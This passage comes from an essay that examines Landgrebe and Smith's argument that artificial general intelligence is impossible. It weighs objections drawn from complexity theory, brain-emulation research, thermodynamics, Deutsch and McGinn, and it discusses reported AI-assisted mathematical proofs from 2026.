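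The size limit *K* is another weakness. Hirahara's result concerns learners that must find a program within that limit, whereas an engineer may accept one a thousand times longer than necessary. Researchers have tried since the 1980s to show that learning is NP-hard even without such a limit, and *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) reports that they have not yet succeeded. It describes a result by Applebaum, Barak and Xiao that the usual kinds of proof could work only if another widely believed conjecture were false.

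In 2026, Guerzhoy published an objection in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem. Guerzhoy identifies a step that doesn't follow, which defeats the theorem's main conclusion, but has not shown that human behaviour is learnable and does not claim to. Defending the conclusion would require a mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has, and a proof that this particular distribution is hard to learn.

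The same gap weakens a related result that is closer to Landgrebe and Smith's position. Patricia Rich and colleagues imagined a "Dr. Conjectura" who tries to infer from behaviour which mental processes produce it, and proved that this inference is also intractable. Against Professional Philosophy's *Intractability in Cognitive Science* (2025) takes the proof to show that the difficulties of cognitive science are mathematical and not just practical. If that were right, Landgrebe and Smith would have a theorem to support their claim that nobody can obtain a model of the mind. But this proof is also about the worst case, and real scientists can record from neurons and stimulate them as well as observe behaviour.

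### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026 AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, one of the best-known assumptions about hard problems. The hypothesis, which dates from 1999, concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with *n* yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions, each with three alternatives, such as "Anna comes, or Ben comes, or Carla stays away". The question is whether some choice of values meets every condition. Trying every combination takes 2^*n* steps. The best method known in the summer of 2026 needed about 1.307^*n*, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)* (2026). Under the hypothesis, researchers might keep lowering the 1.307 but could never eliminate exponential growth.

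On 26 October OpenAI published a method that solves 3-SAT in subexponential time, which refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and Anthropic announced its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI's model found its proof on 16 October and that the proof checker Lean confirmed it the next day. OpenAI's method also counts the solutions. By a rough formula in Aaronson (2026), it takes about exp(*n*/√log *n*) steps. This grows more slowly than any exponential but much faster than any polynomial, so P versus NP is still open. The method has no practical use. Taken literally, with natural logarithms, the formula implies that the new method overtakes the old one only at about a million variables, where both would need more than 10^100,000 steps.

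This does not affect the Ingenia theorem, which assumes NP ⊄ BPP rather than the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Only a polynomial-time method for NP-hard problems would make that assumption false. Such a method would also make learning far easier. Hirahara and Nanashima's *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference* describes an algorithm that could predict the output of any efficient random process in polynomial time, if a certain measure of how far data can be compressed were easy to compute. That measure is easy to compute if P equals NP.

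But the refutation weakens the step from "intractable" to "astronomical". According to the theorem, the work grows faster than every polynomial. This includes growth as mild as *n*^(log log *n*), which for *n* = 1,000 is about ten billion steps (with logarithms to base 2), or a few seconds on a laptop. Researchers can no longer use the Exponential Time Hypothesis to get from NP-hardness to exponential running times. The episode is also a warning about unproved assumptions. Ryan Williams of MIT had long doubted the hypothesis, but Ramamohan Paturi, who helped propose it, was surprised by the refutation, according to The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions*.

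Even if an assumption of this kind is true, it concerns only the hardest cases. Lecture notes from MIT point out that programs often solve 3-SAT problems from industry very efficiently, although they still fail on some. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) argues that AI and other advances already provide most of the benefits people expected from P = NP, while codes remain unbreakable. A forum post, *10 quick takes about AGI*, claims that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI. That is too strong, because encryption works only if typical cases are hard as well. But nobody has shown that ordinary human tasks are hard in the same way as breaking a code.

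### Whether the same barriers bind people

If brains are computable, the halting problem and Gödel's theorem limit people just as they limit machines. Wolpert's theorem limits both whether or not brains are computable. These limits therefore cannot explain why people could do something that machines can't, unless Penrose is right about unknown physics.

Intractability is less straightforward, because van Rooij and colleagues claim that human-like minds are hard to *make*, not hard to run. In *Taxonomizing Arguments*, Guerzhoy replies that evolution made some. If a physical process can't produce language users in any reasonable time unless P equals NP, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. By one estimate, about 10^40 cells, or roughly 2^133, have ever lived here, so a blind search through 2^1,000 possibilities would almost certainly have failed.

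Evolution, however, produced whatever survived, and people later called the result human-like. Ingenia has to match a target that already exists, which may be much harder. But then the theorem concerns imitating humans, which AGI does not require, since a machine that behaved quite unlike a human would qualify.

Children are a closer parallel to Ingenia. They learn to talk like the people around them from samples of those people's behaviour, and by age six most speak fluently after hearing some tens of millions of words. Evolution has prepared their brains for the task, so they are not universal learners, but the theorem also applies to learners with a head start. If human language were one of the hard distributions, and the assumption behind the theorem were true, children could not learn it either. Complexity theory provides no estimate of how long engineers will need to give a machine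 a comparable head start.

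## Whether building an intelligence requires predicting one

Landgrebe and Smith's argument has two engineering premises: that emulating the human neurocognitive system is the only route to AGI (A2), and that nobody can emulate a system without a model that predicts it (B1). If either is false, AGI could be possible even though nobody can predict a brain.

Sheepdog breeding is a reason to doubt that building an intelligence requires predicting one. Breeders produced the border collie, which can gather a flock on a hillside it has never seen, by choosing which dogs to mate, without a model of a dog's brain. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that the breeders started with animals that were already intelligent. They also concede that people can create intelligence without any mathematics, by having children. So their claim must be that machines are different, because nobody can build one without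 predicting what it will do.

### Coping with storms and markets

Simon traces one argument about machines to Landgrebe and Smith's *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence* (2021) and reconstructs it roughly as follows.

1. Some complex systems have no adequate and synoptic computational model.
2. People cope with the world.
3. If brains are computers, people can cope only by having adequate and synoptic models of some of these systems.
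4. So brains are not computers.

Simon objects in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* that "cope" has two meanings. If it means doing as well as someone who had adequate models of storms and markets, premise 2 is false, because people don't do nearly so well. They pack both sunscreen and an umbrella, and most investors fail to beat the stock market. If it only means getting by, premise 2 is true but premise 3 is false, since rules of thumb are often enough and a computer can follow those too.

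Simon also mentions the Watt governor, which kept steam engines running at a steady speed. Two heavy balls hang from a spindle that the engine turns. If the engine speeds up because its load has dropped, the balls swing outwards and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. If the engine slows down, the balls sink and the valve opens. The governor corrects for changes in load that nobody predicted, without a model of the factory that causes them.

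Landgrebe and Smith reply that this argument is not in their book, and they agree that it has a flaw. They also call premises 1 and 3 false, but calling premise 1 false must be a slip, because premise 1 is much the same as their own B2. Their remedy is to stop thinking of the brain as a computer. They add that human intelligence, unlike that of other animals, applies to any subject at any place and time. But being able to think about a stock market crash is different from coping well with one.

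Simon's objection therefore survives. It even counts against B2, because Landgrebe and Smith call a model adequate if its errors make no difference to the task. A forecast with a 60 per cent chance of rain is adequate for deciding whether to take an umbrella. If rough models are enough for coping, they are adequate by this standard, and Landgrebe and Smith can object only that such models don't cover the whole system, which people's own ideas about the weather don't do either. Simon's objection does not show that a computer could cope as well as a person.

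### One hurricane or any hurricane

In Simon's other reconstruction, the argument is that nobody can model a brain adequately, that nobody can emulate one faithfully enough without such a model, and that brains are therefore not computers. Simon replies that a faithful emulation could be either a copy of one particular brain that makes the same choices as the original, or a new system of the same kind.

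Simulating realistic hurricanes is a different task from forecasting where a particular hurricane will come ashore. To set premiums, insurers simulate thousands of storm seasons and check that the storms reach land about as often, and with about the same strength, as those in the records. The simulated storms are not forecasts of particular real storms. Similarly, a simple program can produce a convincing series of coin tosses without being able to predict the next toss of a real coin.

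Building AGI requires only a system of the right kind. Simon adds that artificial neural networks are also hard to copy exactly. A small error in the strength of one connection may lead the copy to decide a close case differently, and its later behaviour may drift far from the original's. So our inability to predict a particular brain does not set brains apart from machines.

An AGI might also behave differently from every human. Simon compares this to the SP-1200, a 1980s drum machine and sampler that placed beats on a fixed grid and so lost the tiny variations in a human drummer's timing. The records musicians made with it were still music. Anyone who denied this would have to show that music requires those variations, not merely that the records lacked them.

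Landgrebe and Smith reply, as they did about the Game of Life, that a machine is not complex just because its output resembles a complex system's, and they give ChatGPT as an example. This may be true, but their definition of AGI requires a machine to cope, not to be complex. They also need the premise that only a complex system can do what people do, which Simon finds unproven.

Whether an imitation is good enough also depends on what it imitates. A simulated calculator gives real sums, unlike a simulated storm, which can't make anyone wet. Rapaport thinks cognition is like the calculator because it consists of processing information.

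Simon's distinction shows that even if nobody can predict a particular brain, it does not follow that nobody can build a mind. It does not explain how to build one. Makers of artificial hurricanes can use long records and well-tested physics, and Simon accepts that nobody has yet shown that the same can be done for minds. The distinction helps less with mind uploading, the idea that a person could survive as software, because an upload should presumably resemble one particular person. But Simon notes that people change a good deal over their lives without becoming someone else.

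### How much a machine must copy

Rapaport makes a similar point using the distinction between simulation and emulation. Two programs can alphabetize a list of names in quite different ways without the user noticing. Rapaport thinks most AI researchers want only a simulation of intelligence, which gets the same results by any method.

An emulation would also have to copy a particular person's brain, because there is no generic human brain. Rapaport cites his colleague Stuart Shapiro's remark that human-level intelligence covers a range, and a machine only has to fall somewhere within it. Rapaport compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who argues that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough.

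Landgrebe and Smith answer that they never asked for a perfect emulation, and that Rapaport is the one obsessed with perfection, since he uses the word in some form 33 times. Their premises do not mention perfection, but Rapaport quotes passages from the book that come close to requiring it. One says that "inexact predictions are insufficient" for an AGI meant to replace people in complex tasks. Another says that self-driving cars need the kind of reliability that a mathematical proof provides. We have no such proof for human drivers, and a car that had half as many serious accidents as people do would be a great improvement, even if some of its accidents were of a new kind.

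Landgrebe and Smith also answer Rapaport's question of what turbulence has to do with cognition. They say that the brain's blood vessels are full of turbulence, which is mostly wrong for a healthy brain. Flow in a pipe normally stays smooth up to a Reynolds number of about 2,000. In one of the brain's large arteries, about three millimetres wide, blood moves at roughly 0.6 metres per second, which gives a Reynolds number of about 500. In the capillaries the number is far below 1. Their claim that the brain's electrical activity has features of turbulence is better supported, since some neuroscientists describe it in similar terms. But they would still have to show that a machine needs to reproduce those features to think.

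### Machines that surprise their makers

In a 2022 review, the AI researcher Walid Saba calls the book perhaps the strongest argument ever made against human-level AI, but disputes that building an intelligence requires modelling it. He recalls a remark by John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, that people can build systems they cannot understand. For example, a program in McCarthy's language LISP can rewrite itself as it runs. Saba argues that although such programs run on ordinary computers, nobody can model their behaviour mathematically, because predicting it would mean solving the halting problem.

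This is too strong, since some self-rewriting programs are easy to follow. Landgrebe and Smith could also class such a program as a logic system, as they do GPT-3. But the example does show that someone can know all the rules of a system and still have to run it to find out what it will do.

Neural networks are a better test of B1, because people use them for tasks that once required human intelligence. The makers choose a network with adjustable parameters θ and a loss *L*(θ), which measures the network's errors on a set of examples. A computer then repeats the step

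θ ← θ − η∇*L*(θ)

many times. Here ∇*L* is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η is a small positive number, so that each step slightly reduces the errors. The makers specify the objective and the procedure. They don't specify how the finished network will reach its answers, and they often can't foresee what it will answer.

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed a small neural network that had learned to add numbers modulo 113, as a clock adds hours modulo 12. The network turned each number into an angle and combined the angles using trigonometric formulas. Nobody had programmed this method, and the researchers discovered it only by studying the network after training.

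Landgrebe and Smith reply that the network is itself the model. They describe it as an implicit mathematical model that an optimisation algorithm produces from training data, and they point out that it behaves deterministically once in use. Anyone who has the parameters, the input and any random numbers the program uses can calculate the output.

That is correct, but it makes B1 much weaker. If a trained network counts as the required model, engineers can get one without first being able to predict anything. B1 then excludes no software, and the argument depends entirely on whether training can ever find a network good enough for the task (B2). If a trained network does not count, engineers are already building systems that do some of what people do without the kind of model B1 describes. Landgrebe and Smith could say that B1 applies only to emulations of brains, and that these networks are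 not emulations. But then the networks are another possible route to AGI, and A2 needs a separate argument to rule them out.

In answer to other critics, they also concede that engineers must have some way of testing a machine but say that it need not be mathematical, which fits badly with B1. Their example is the friction of car and aeroplane tyres, for which they say there is no mathematical model. Tyre makers test their products on roads and runways, much as AI developers test networks on tasks that were not in the training data.

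Tests of this kind don't guarantee how a machine will behave in untested situations. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) suggests, half in jest, that this is what the book really shows. People build things they don't understand all the time, so complexity may not prevent them from building an AI, but it may prevent them from ever proving that it is safe. This conclusion is easier to defend than Landgrebe and Smith's, but the claim that no one could ever prove an AI safe would also need a proof.

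### Evolution had no model

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) offers another reason to think that intelligence can arise without prediction. He argues that evolution produced human-level intelligence mechanically and without foresight, so people, who do have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. One way would be to evolve programs on a computer by repeatedly making random changes and keeping the versions that do best. Chalmers also mentions machine learning.

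Chalmers admits that one can resist the argument by saying that evolution may have needed enormous luck, or a history too complicated for anyone to repeat. Luck is a serious worry because anyone who asks the question must live on a planet where intelligence evolved, however rarely that happens. But crows and octopuses also solve problems flexibly, and their ancestors separated from ours hundreds of millions of years ago, so at least some of the steps towards intelligence have happened more than once.

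According to Philosophy News, Landgrebe and Smith reply in the book that Chalmers wrongly treats evolution and human activity as equivalent. In their answers to critics, they add that nobody has a mathematical model of how evolution works, and that a machine cannot evolve because its designers fix its phase space in advance. Engineers do lack the billions of years and the whole planet that evolution had. But the lack of a model counts against B1, since evolution produced intelligence without one. A fixed phase space is also less restrictive than it sounds, just as a fixed alphabet doesn't limit writers to old ideas.

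Chalmers also argues that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to emulate it. Philosophy News reports that Landgrebe and Smith object to the word "machine" because living things make their own energy-carrying molecules, survive and reproduce. They also say that nobody can model even an archaeum, a single-celled organism in which more than 100,000 biomolecules interact.

Biologists have made some progress in modelling a simpler cell. In 2022 Zane Thornburg and colleagues simulated a bacterium whose genome other researchers had cut to 493 genes. They modelled its metabolism, DNA replication and growth, and the simulated cell took about as long to double as the real one. This is still a partial model of a very unusual cell. But an AGI would not have to make its own fuel or reproduce, so the difficulty of modelling those abilities matters only if intelligence depends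 on them.

### How far brain emulation has come

If A2 were true, nobody could build AGI until someone had emulated a human brain. By the end of 2025, researchers had modelled parts of the nervous systems of small animals. Some of these models predict which neurons will respond to a stimulus, some forecast activity a few seconds ahead, and others produce realistic movement.

In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated the neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* one at a time and recorded how the others responded. The responses often differed from what the wiring diagram suggested, partly because neurons also release molecules that reach cells they have no synapse with. This supports Landgrebe and Smith's view that a list of parts and connections is not yet a model. However, the recordings predicted the worm's spontaneous neural activity better than the wiring diagram did.

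In December 2024 a team in Beijing published BAAIWorm, which combines detailed models of 136 of the worm's 302 neurons with a simulated body in a simulated fluid. The team adjusted the connections to match recorded patterns of activity. The virtual worm moves towards an attractive target in a zigzag like a real worm's. The simulation does not predict where any particular worm would go, so in Simon's terms it is a new worm rather than a copy of an old one.

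More of the fruit fly's behaviour follows from its wiring. In October 2024 the FlyWire project published a map of an adult fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to build a model in which every neuron follows the same rule, adding up its inputs and firing when the total passes a threshold. When they activated the neurons that taste sugar, the model predicted which other neurons would respond, including those that make the fly extend its proboscis to feed. About nine in ten of the predictions they checked agreed with experiments. The predictions were about which neurons take part in feeding and grooming, not exactly when they fire.

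Engineers can also get fly-like behaviour without copying a fly's wiring. In 2025 Roman Vaxenburg and colleagues published a detailed physical simulation of a fly's body, controlled by artificial neural networks. They trained the networks on recordings of real flies until the virtual fly walked and flew much like them. This is a small counterexample to the idea behind A2, though walking and flying are a long way from general intelligence.

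ZAPBench, a test that Google and its research partners released in 2025, measures how well programs can forecast the activity of one particular zebrafish brain. It uses a two-hour recording of more than 70,000 neurons, most of the larva's brain, made while the fish responded to changing lights and patterns. A program receives a stretch of this recording and has to predict each neuron's activity over about the next 30 seconds. The best programs beat simple rules, such as assuming that each neuron will stay at its recent average, but their advantage was greatest over the first few seconds. The test does not cover the fish's thoughts or its life outside the laboratory.

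The most accurate models of the mouse brain cover only the parts that handle vision. Eric Wang and colleagues (2025) recorded more than 900 minutes of activity from the visual cortex of eight mice as they watched film clips, and trained a neural network to predict how each neuron would respond. The network needed only a little extra data to make good predictions for a new mouse. It also predicted responses to moving dots and other patterns quite unlike the films it was trained on. But even a perfect model of this kind could not predict a neuron's response exactly, because the response varies a little each time the mouse sees the same clip.

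In November 2025, a team from Japan and the Allen Institute in Seattle ran a much larger simulation, a model of the whole mouse cortex, on the supercomputer Fugaku. The model had about nine million neurons and 26 billion synapses, but it could not learn and received no realistic sensory input. The team showed that a computer could run a model of that size, but did not show that the model would behave like a mouse.

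## Whether the limit lies in mathematics, in physics or in human cleverness

In the foreword to their book, Landgrebe and Smith compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. They think it is as vain to hope for a new mathematics that could describe the human mind as it is to hope for a new physics that would allow perpetual motion. "We are not holding our breath," Barry Smith said of the new mathematics in the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher* (2022). It would have to go further than Newton and Leibniz did with the calculus, and they write that the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg concluded that it will never come.

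The AGI researchers Cassio Pennachin and Ben Goertzel had already rejected the comparison in 2007. They wrote that well-established physical laws rule out perpetual motion, but nothing in known science rules out AGI. They called AGI "merely an engineering problem", though a very difficult one. Landgrebe and Smith quote this as typical of people who have never considered that mathematics might stand in the way, while Rapaport quotes it with approval.

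### Two meanings of "cannot"

Rapaport divides the premise that nobody can model complex systems (B2) into two claims: the "Epistemic Cannot", that no currently known mathematical methods can model them, and the "Logical Cannot", that there cannot be any other methods. Rapaport argues that Landgrebe and Smith assert the Logical Cannot but support only the Epistemic one.

Their wording supports this. They write that complex systems do not meet the conditions for "any known type of mathematical model", and that no existing form of mathematics can model the central nervous system. They accept that mathematicians will discover new types of model, but add that modelling complex systems would require a revolution that leaders in the field have ruled out. Rapaport replies that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus either, yet their descendants invented it.

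Rapaport also found a gap in their survey of existing methods. They list three types of logic that a computer can handle, and he names three more. One of them, relevance logic, had been a research topic for about 40 years at Buffalo, where both Rapaport and Barry Smith work. If the survey misses known methods, it is weak evidence about methods that nobody has discovered yet.

A proof of a Logical Cannot has to cover methods that nobody has thought of yet. For over 2,000 years, people tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a ruler and compass. Any such construction produces only lengths that one can get from 1 by arithmetic and square roots. For a circle of radius 1, the side of the square would have to be √π. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that π is not a solution of any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, so no ruler-and-compass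 construction can produce √π, including those nobody has tried. Landgrebe and Smith would need to find something that all possible mathematical models have in common, and then prove that no adequate model of a brain can have it.

Even an impossibility proof may matter little in practice. In 1824 Niels Abel proved that no general formula made of arithmetic and roots solves all equations of the fifth degree. Such formulas fail for *x*⁵ − *x* − 1 = 0, for example, but a pocket calculator can approximate its real solution, 1.1673, in a few steps. To show that brains cannot be modelled mathematically, a proof would therefore have to rule out good approximations as well as an exact formula.

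Saba finds it convincing that no known mathematics can model the mind, but makes the same objection, that "never" is a very long time. Landgrebe and Smith could fairly reply that a long record of failure is evidence that the problem is hard, but they claim much more than that.

### A limit in human biology

In their 2024 answer to Rapaport, Landgrebe and Smith asked why people will never be able to build such models, given that technology evolves. They replied that technology evolves "in accordance with and not against the laws of thermodynamics". They called the restriction "not technical" and traced it to "the (almost certainly biological) foundations of our mathematical skills". They argued that these skills are limited to describing and predicting regularities, and that mathematical models cannot capture irregularities.

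The 2024 reply makes a different argument from the book. The book defines a mathematical impossibility as one that holds for a priori reasons of mathematics, and not because of any shortcomings in data, hardware, software "or human brains". Fjelland, a philosopher who agrees with the book about AGI, still describes its thesis as one of mathematical impossibility in *Computers will not acquire general intelligence* (2024). But the reply places the limit in the biology of our mathematical skills, which is a shortcoming of human brains, so it does not describe a mathematical impossibility by the book's own definition. It does not describe a law of physics either. It makes an empirical claim about what humans can work out, and offers no psychological or biological evidence for it.

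A limit of human cleverness would apply to human brains and anything that shares their weakness. Microscopes overcame biological limits of human eyesight. If some tool could do the same for mathematics, the limit would be technical. Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that no tool could. They can't assume that machines will never be better mathematicians than people, because that is close to what they want to prove.

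The argument from irregularity is stronger without the biology. There are 2^*n* strings of *n* bits, but fewer than 2^(*n*−10) descriptions that are more than ten bits shorter. So no method of description, whatever mind uses it, can shorten even one string in a thousand by more than ten bits. Landgrebe and Smith similarly argue in *Reality cannot be turned into mathematics* that predictive models will only ever cover small portions of reality, because models rely on regularities and most systems do not behave regularly.

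But intelligent behaviour is full of regularities, or nobody could follow a conversation. Anything left after describing them all is noise, which a machine can produce with a random number generator. The noise wouldn't match that of a particular brain, but AGI doesn't require it to. Landgrebe and Smith's best answer is that the regularities of human life keep changing. That may be so, but then the difficulty is whether a learner can keep up with the changes, and the argument no longer depends on biology.

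### What thermodynamics forbids

The first law of thermodynamics is that energy is conserved. One version of the second is that no engine working in a cycle can take heat from a single source and turn all of it into work. A ship therefore can't power itself by cooling the sea, although the sea contains an enormous amount of heat. An engine that takes heat from a source at temperature *T*ₕ and releases some of it at a lower temperature *T*ₗ can turn at most a fraction

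1 − *T*ₗ/*T*ₕ

of the heat into work, with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. With steam at 600 kelvin and a river at 300, that is half. These laws limit how much work people can get out of heat. They don't limit how well people can describe the steam.

Landgrebe and Smith believe that thermodynamics does limit what mathematics can describe. They accuse believers in AGI of ignoring the "negative results" of thermodynamics, and say it is a major insight of physics that non-ergodic, driven systems with changing state spaces elude mathematical modelling. They trace their view of complex systems to Ilya Prigogine, who won the 1977 Nobel Prize in chemistry for work on systems far from equilibrium.

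Prigogine, however, built mathematical models of driven systems. A well-known one, which Prigogine published with René Lefever in 1968, describes a chemical reaction with a constant supply of two ingredients at concentrations *A* and *B*. The concentrations *x* and *y* of two intermediate substances obey

d*x*/d*t* = *A* + *x*²*y* − (*B* + 1)*x*

d*y*/d*t* = *Bx* − *x*²*y*,

in suitable units. If *B* is less than 1 + *A*², the mixture settles down. If *B* is greater, *x* and *y* rise and fall in an endless cycle, like a chemical clock. With *A* = 1, the clock starts once *B* passes 2. The list of variables stays fixed, so this is much simpler than a brain, but it shows that a constant supply of energy or matter does not by itself prevent modelling.

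Thermodynamics also has exact results for systems that someone drives hard. In 1997 Christopher Jarzynski proved that

⟨e^(−*W*/*kT*)⟩ = e^(−Δ*F*/*kT*).

Here *W* is the work done on a system in one run of a process, and the angle brackets mean an average over many runs that all start in equilibrium at temperature *T*. Δ*F* is the difference in free energy, roughly the energy available for work, and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. The equation holds however far the process drives the system from equilibrium. Physicists confirmed it in 2002 by pulling single RNA molecules apart.

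Much of thermodynamics is about predicting systems without knowing their details. The entropy of water implies that specifying the exact microscopic state of a glassful at room temperature would take about 10^26 bits. Nobody needs that information to predict when the water will boil. A computer running a model has to obey thermodynamics, which affects how much energy the calculation uses but does not prevent anyone from finding the model.

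Another weakness of the comparison with perpetual motion is that nobody has ever found a perpetual motion machine in nature, whereas billions of intelligent brains exist and obey the laws of thermodynamics. No physical law can therefore rule out intelligent matter. Landgrebe and Smith agree that brains obey physics, and they are right that technology must too, but an AGI would not need to break any physical law that brains obey.

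### Deutsch's thesis

David Deutsch, the physicist behind the principle that computers can simulate any finite physical system, defends nearly the opposite view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). Eliason's *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch* quotes Deutsch's thesis that every physical transformation is either impossible because the laws of nature forbid it or achievable given the right knowledge. One of Deutsch's examples, included in Sivers's notes, *The Beginning of Infinity*, is a simple fusion reactor. No law of physics forbids one, so building it can only be a matter of knowing how. Landgrebe and Smith also use fusion as their example of a technical limit, so they agree with Deutsch about reactors but not about minds.

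Deutsch argues that any transformation the laws of nature allow can be achieved, given the right knowledge. If the laws allowed a transformation that nobody could achieve, whatever they knew, every attempt would fail, and that would be a testable regularity. Deutsch holds that every regularity in nature has an explanation, which must be a law of nature or follow from one. The laws would therefore forbid the transformation, which contradicts the assumption that they allow it. Since brains exist, the laws allow intelligent matter, and if computers can simulate any physical system, the laws also allow intelligent computers. AGI must then be achievable, given the right knowledge.

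Some tasks are easy with the right knowledge but practically impossible without it. One example is opening a file locked with a 256-bit key. Typing in the right key takes a minute and breaks no law of physics. But there are about 10^77 possible keys, and a machine that tried 10^18 a second would need about 10^59 seconds to try them all, while the universe is only about 4 × 10^17 seconds old.

Deutsch can answer this, because his thesis applies to transformations "in a given time with given resources". Opening the file within a century without starting with the key is a different task from opening it with the key, and the laws of nature may forbid it. But they may also forbid building an AGI by 2040 for a trillion dollars. The thesis is no use as a forecast, because it doesn't help anyone find out whether they do.

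Some knowledge may also be gone for good, like the words of the burned letter or the secrets of one dead person's brain. But the general design of an intelligent brain is not lost, because new brains grow all the time and scientists can study them.

If Deutsch is right, the only possible obstacles are the laws of nature and missing knowledge. Landgrebe and Smith would then have to name the law that forbids AGI, or accept that the obstacle is missing knowledge. They could still say that nobody will ever acquire that knowledge.

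### Minds that cannot form the idea

The philosopher Colin McGinn gave the best-known argument that some knowledge is out of our reach for biological reasons. In 1989 he defined a kind of mind as *cognitively closed* to a theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead to understanding it. A monkey's mind, for example, is closed to the theory of electrons.

McGinn thought that human minds cannot grasp the explanation of consciousness. We know consciousness through introspection, which reveals nothing about neurons, and we know neurons through the senses, which never show us an experience. McGinn concluded that we cannot get the concept that would connect them from either source, though the connection is natural and another kind of mind might understand it.

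Landgrebe and Smith's biological claim resembles McGinn's, but they don't explain as fully which concept we lack or why we can't form it. McGinn's argument is also controversial. Daniel Dennett objected that a monkey can't even understand the question about electrons, whereas people understand the question about consciousness quite well. His objection makes the comparison with monkeys less persuasive, but it isn't decisive, since people can understand a question without being able to answer it.

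Deutsch rejects the idea that some things are beyond human understanding. *The Beginning of Infinity* discusses the biologist J. B. S. Haldane's suspicion that the universe is "queerer than we *can* suppose", and a similar thought from Richard Dawkins. The argument is that our senses can't detect neutrinos or quasars, so we have no reason to expect our brains to understand them. But physicists have detected neutrinos with instruments since 1956, and Deutsch thinks that understanding can grow in the same way. A line in Goodreads' *The Beginning of Infinity Quotes* attributes the limits of its power to "universal laws" and not to "parochial factors". Paper extends our memory and computers extend our speed, but it is hard to know whether that is enough to let us understand every theory, because nobody can list the ideas that people are unable to have.

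Even if McGinn is right about consciousness, AGI could still be possible. Landgrebe and Smith's definition of AGI requires a machine to cope with the world, and engineers might build such a machine without knowing whether it is conscious.

### What Feynman and Heisenberg thought

Landgrebe and Smith's appeal to Feynman is surprising, because he describes the Epistemic Cannot well but hoped it would be temporary. They cite the lectures he gave to students at Caltech in the early 1960s. In the lecture on viscous fluids, he says that the equations of flow are probably complete and that only the mathematical power to analyse them is missing "today". He suggests that the next great awakening of the human intellect may well bring a way to understand what such equations contain. He adds that people may be wrong to say nobody can write an equation for life, since quantum mechanics may already provide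 one.

For Heisenberg, they cite a book published in 2005, 29 years after his death. They may be thinking of the famous story that Heisenberg wanted to ask God about relativity and turbulence, and expected an answer only about relativity. That story is a joke about how hard turbulence is, and people tell much the same one about the mathematician Horace Lamb. Heisenberg published a statistical theory of turbulence in 1948, which suggests he had some hope of progress.

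If both physicists had said what Landgrebe and Smith report, though, their pessimism would be a good reason not to expect a breakthrough soon, because experts know best which methods have failed. It would be much weaker evidence about methods that nobody had invented yet. Events in mathematics in 2026 show how wrong such pessimism can be.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that in March 2026 Terence Tao explained why mathematicians like him prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis. He said they were pretty sure that solving it would take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Landgrebe and Smith say this sort of advance will never come for complex systems.

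The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which for large enough *s* is

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + ...

Mathematicians extend the zeta function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. Bernhard Riemann conjectured that, apart from the negative even integers, every *s* for which the function equals zero has a real part of ½. The real parts of these zeros limit how irregular the prime numbers can be. There are 455,052,511 primes below ten billion, and a standard smooth formula overestimates this by only about 3,100. If Riemann was right, the formula's error for primes up to *x* never grows much faster than √*x*. So primes follow a strict law even though they seem to turn up at random, but they come from a simple, fixed definition, unlike anything in a brain.

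Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof on 20 November 2026, after about six weeks of work with the company's AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. Experts from the Lean community confirmed the next day that it was correct, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) adds that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

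In an announcement quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge describes dividing the work with Claude. Alpöge had the plan of combining two ideas that worked in a simpler setting, and found the right place to try them. Claude then "far outpaced" Alpöge towards the end, and supplied dozens of the steps that made the plan work. Alpöge does not yet understand the whole argument. According to the Oxford mathematician James Maynard in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), no one else does either.

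It is still unclear whether the proof contains a new type of mathematics. In October, OpenAI had announced an AI proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating, also at Oxford, told Hindustan Times that the October proof used many things people had toyed with but had never managed to combine. His first impression of the full proof was that it was completely different.

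This proof counts against the idea that human biology sets a ceiling on mathematics. People had failed to prove the hypothesis for 167 years, and a week before the announcement forecasters still didn't expect a proof until 2035. Landgrebe and Smith could say that people deserve the credit, because people built Claude, trained it on human mathematics and chose the direction of the search. They say something similar about AI that plays Go. But if so, people can build tools that take them past the limits of their own mathematical skills, and a biological limit on those skills is technical. B1 also doesn't require anyone to understand the model of a brain. A model as long and obscure as this proof would satisfy B1 if it made good predictions.

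### From proofs to models

Proving a theorem is still very different from modelling a brain. The Riemann hypothesis was an exact statement, and a computer could check each step of the proof. Nobody has stated exactly what would make a brain model adequate, and the only way to check one is to compare it with measurements. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that the ability to solve problems like the Riemann hypothesis doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and programming.

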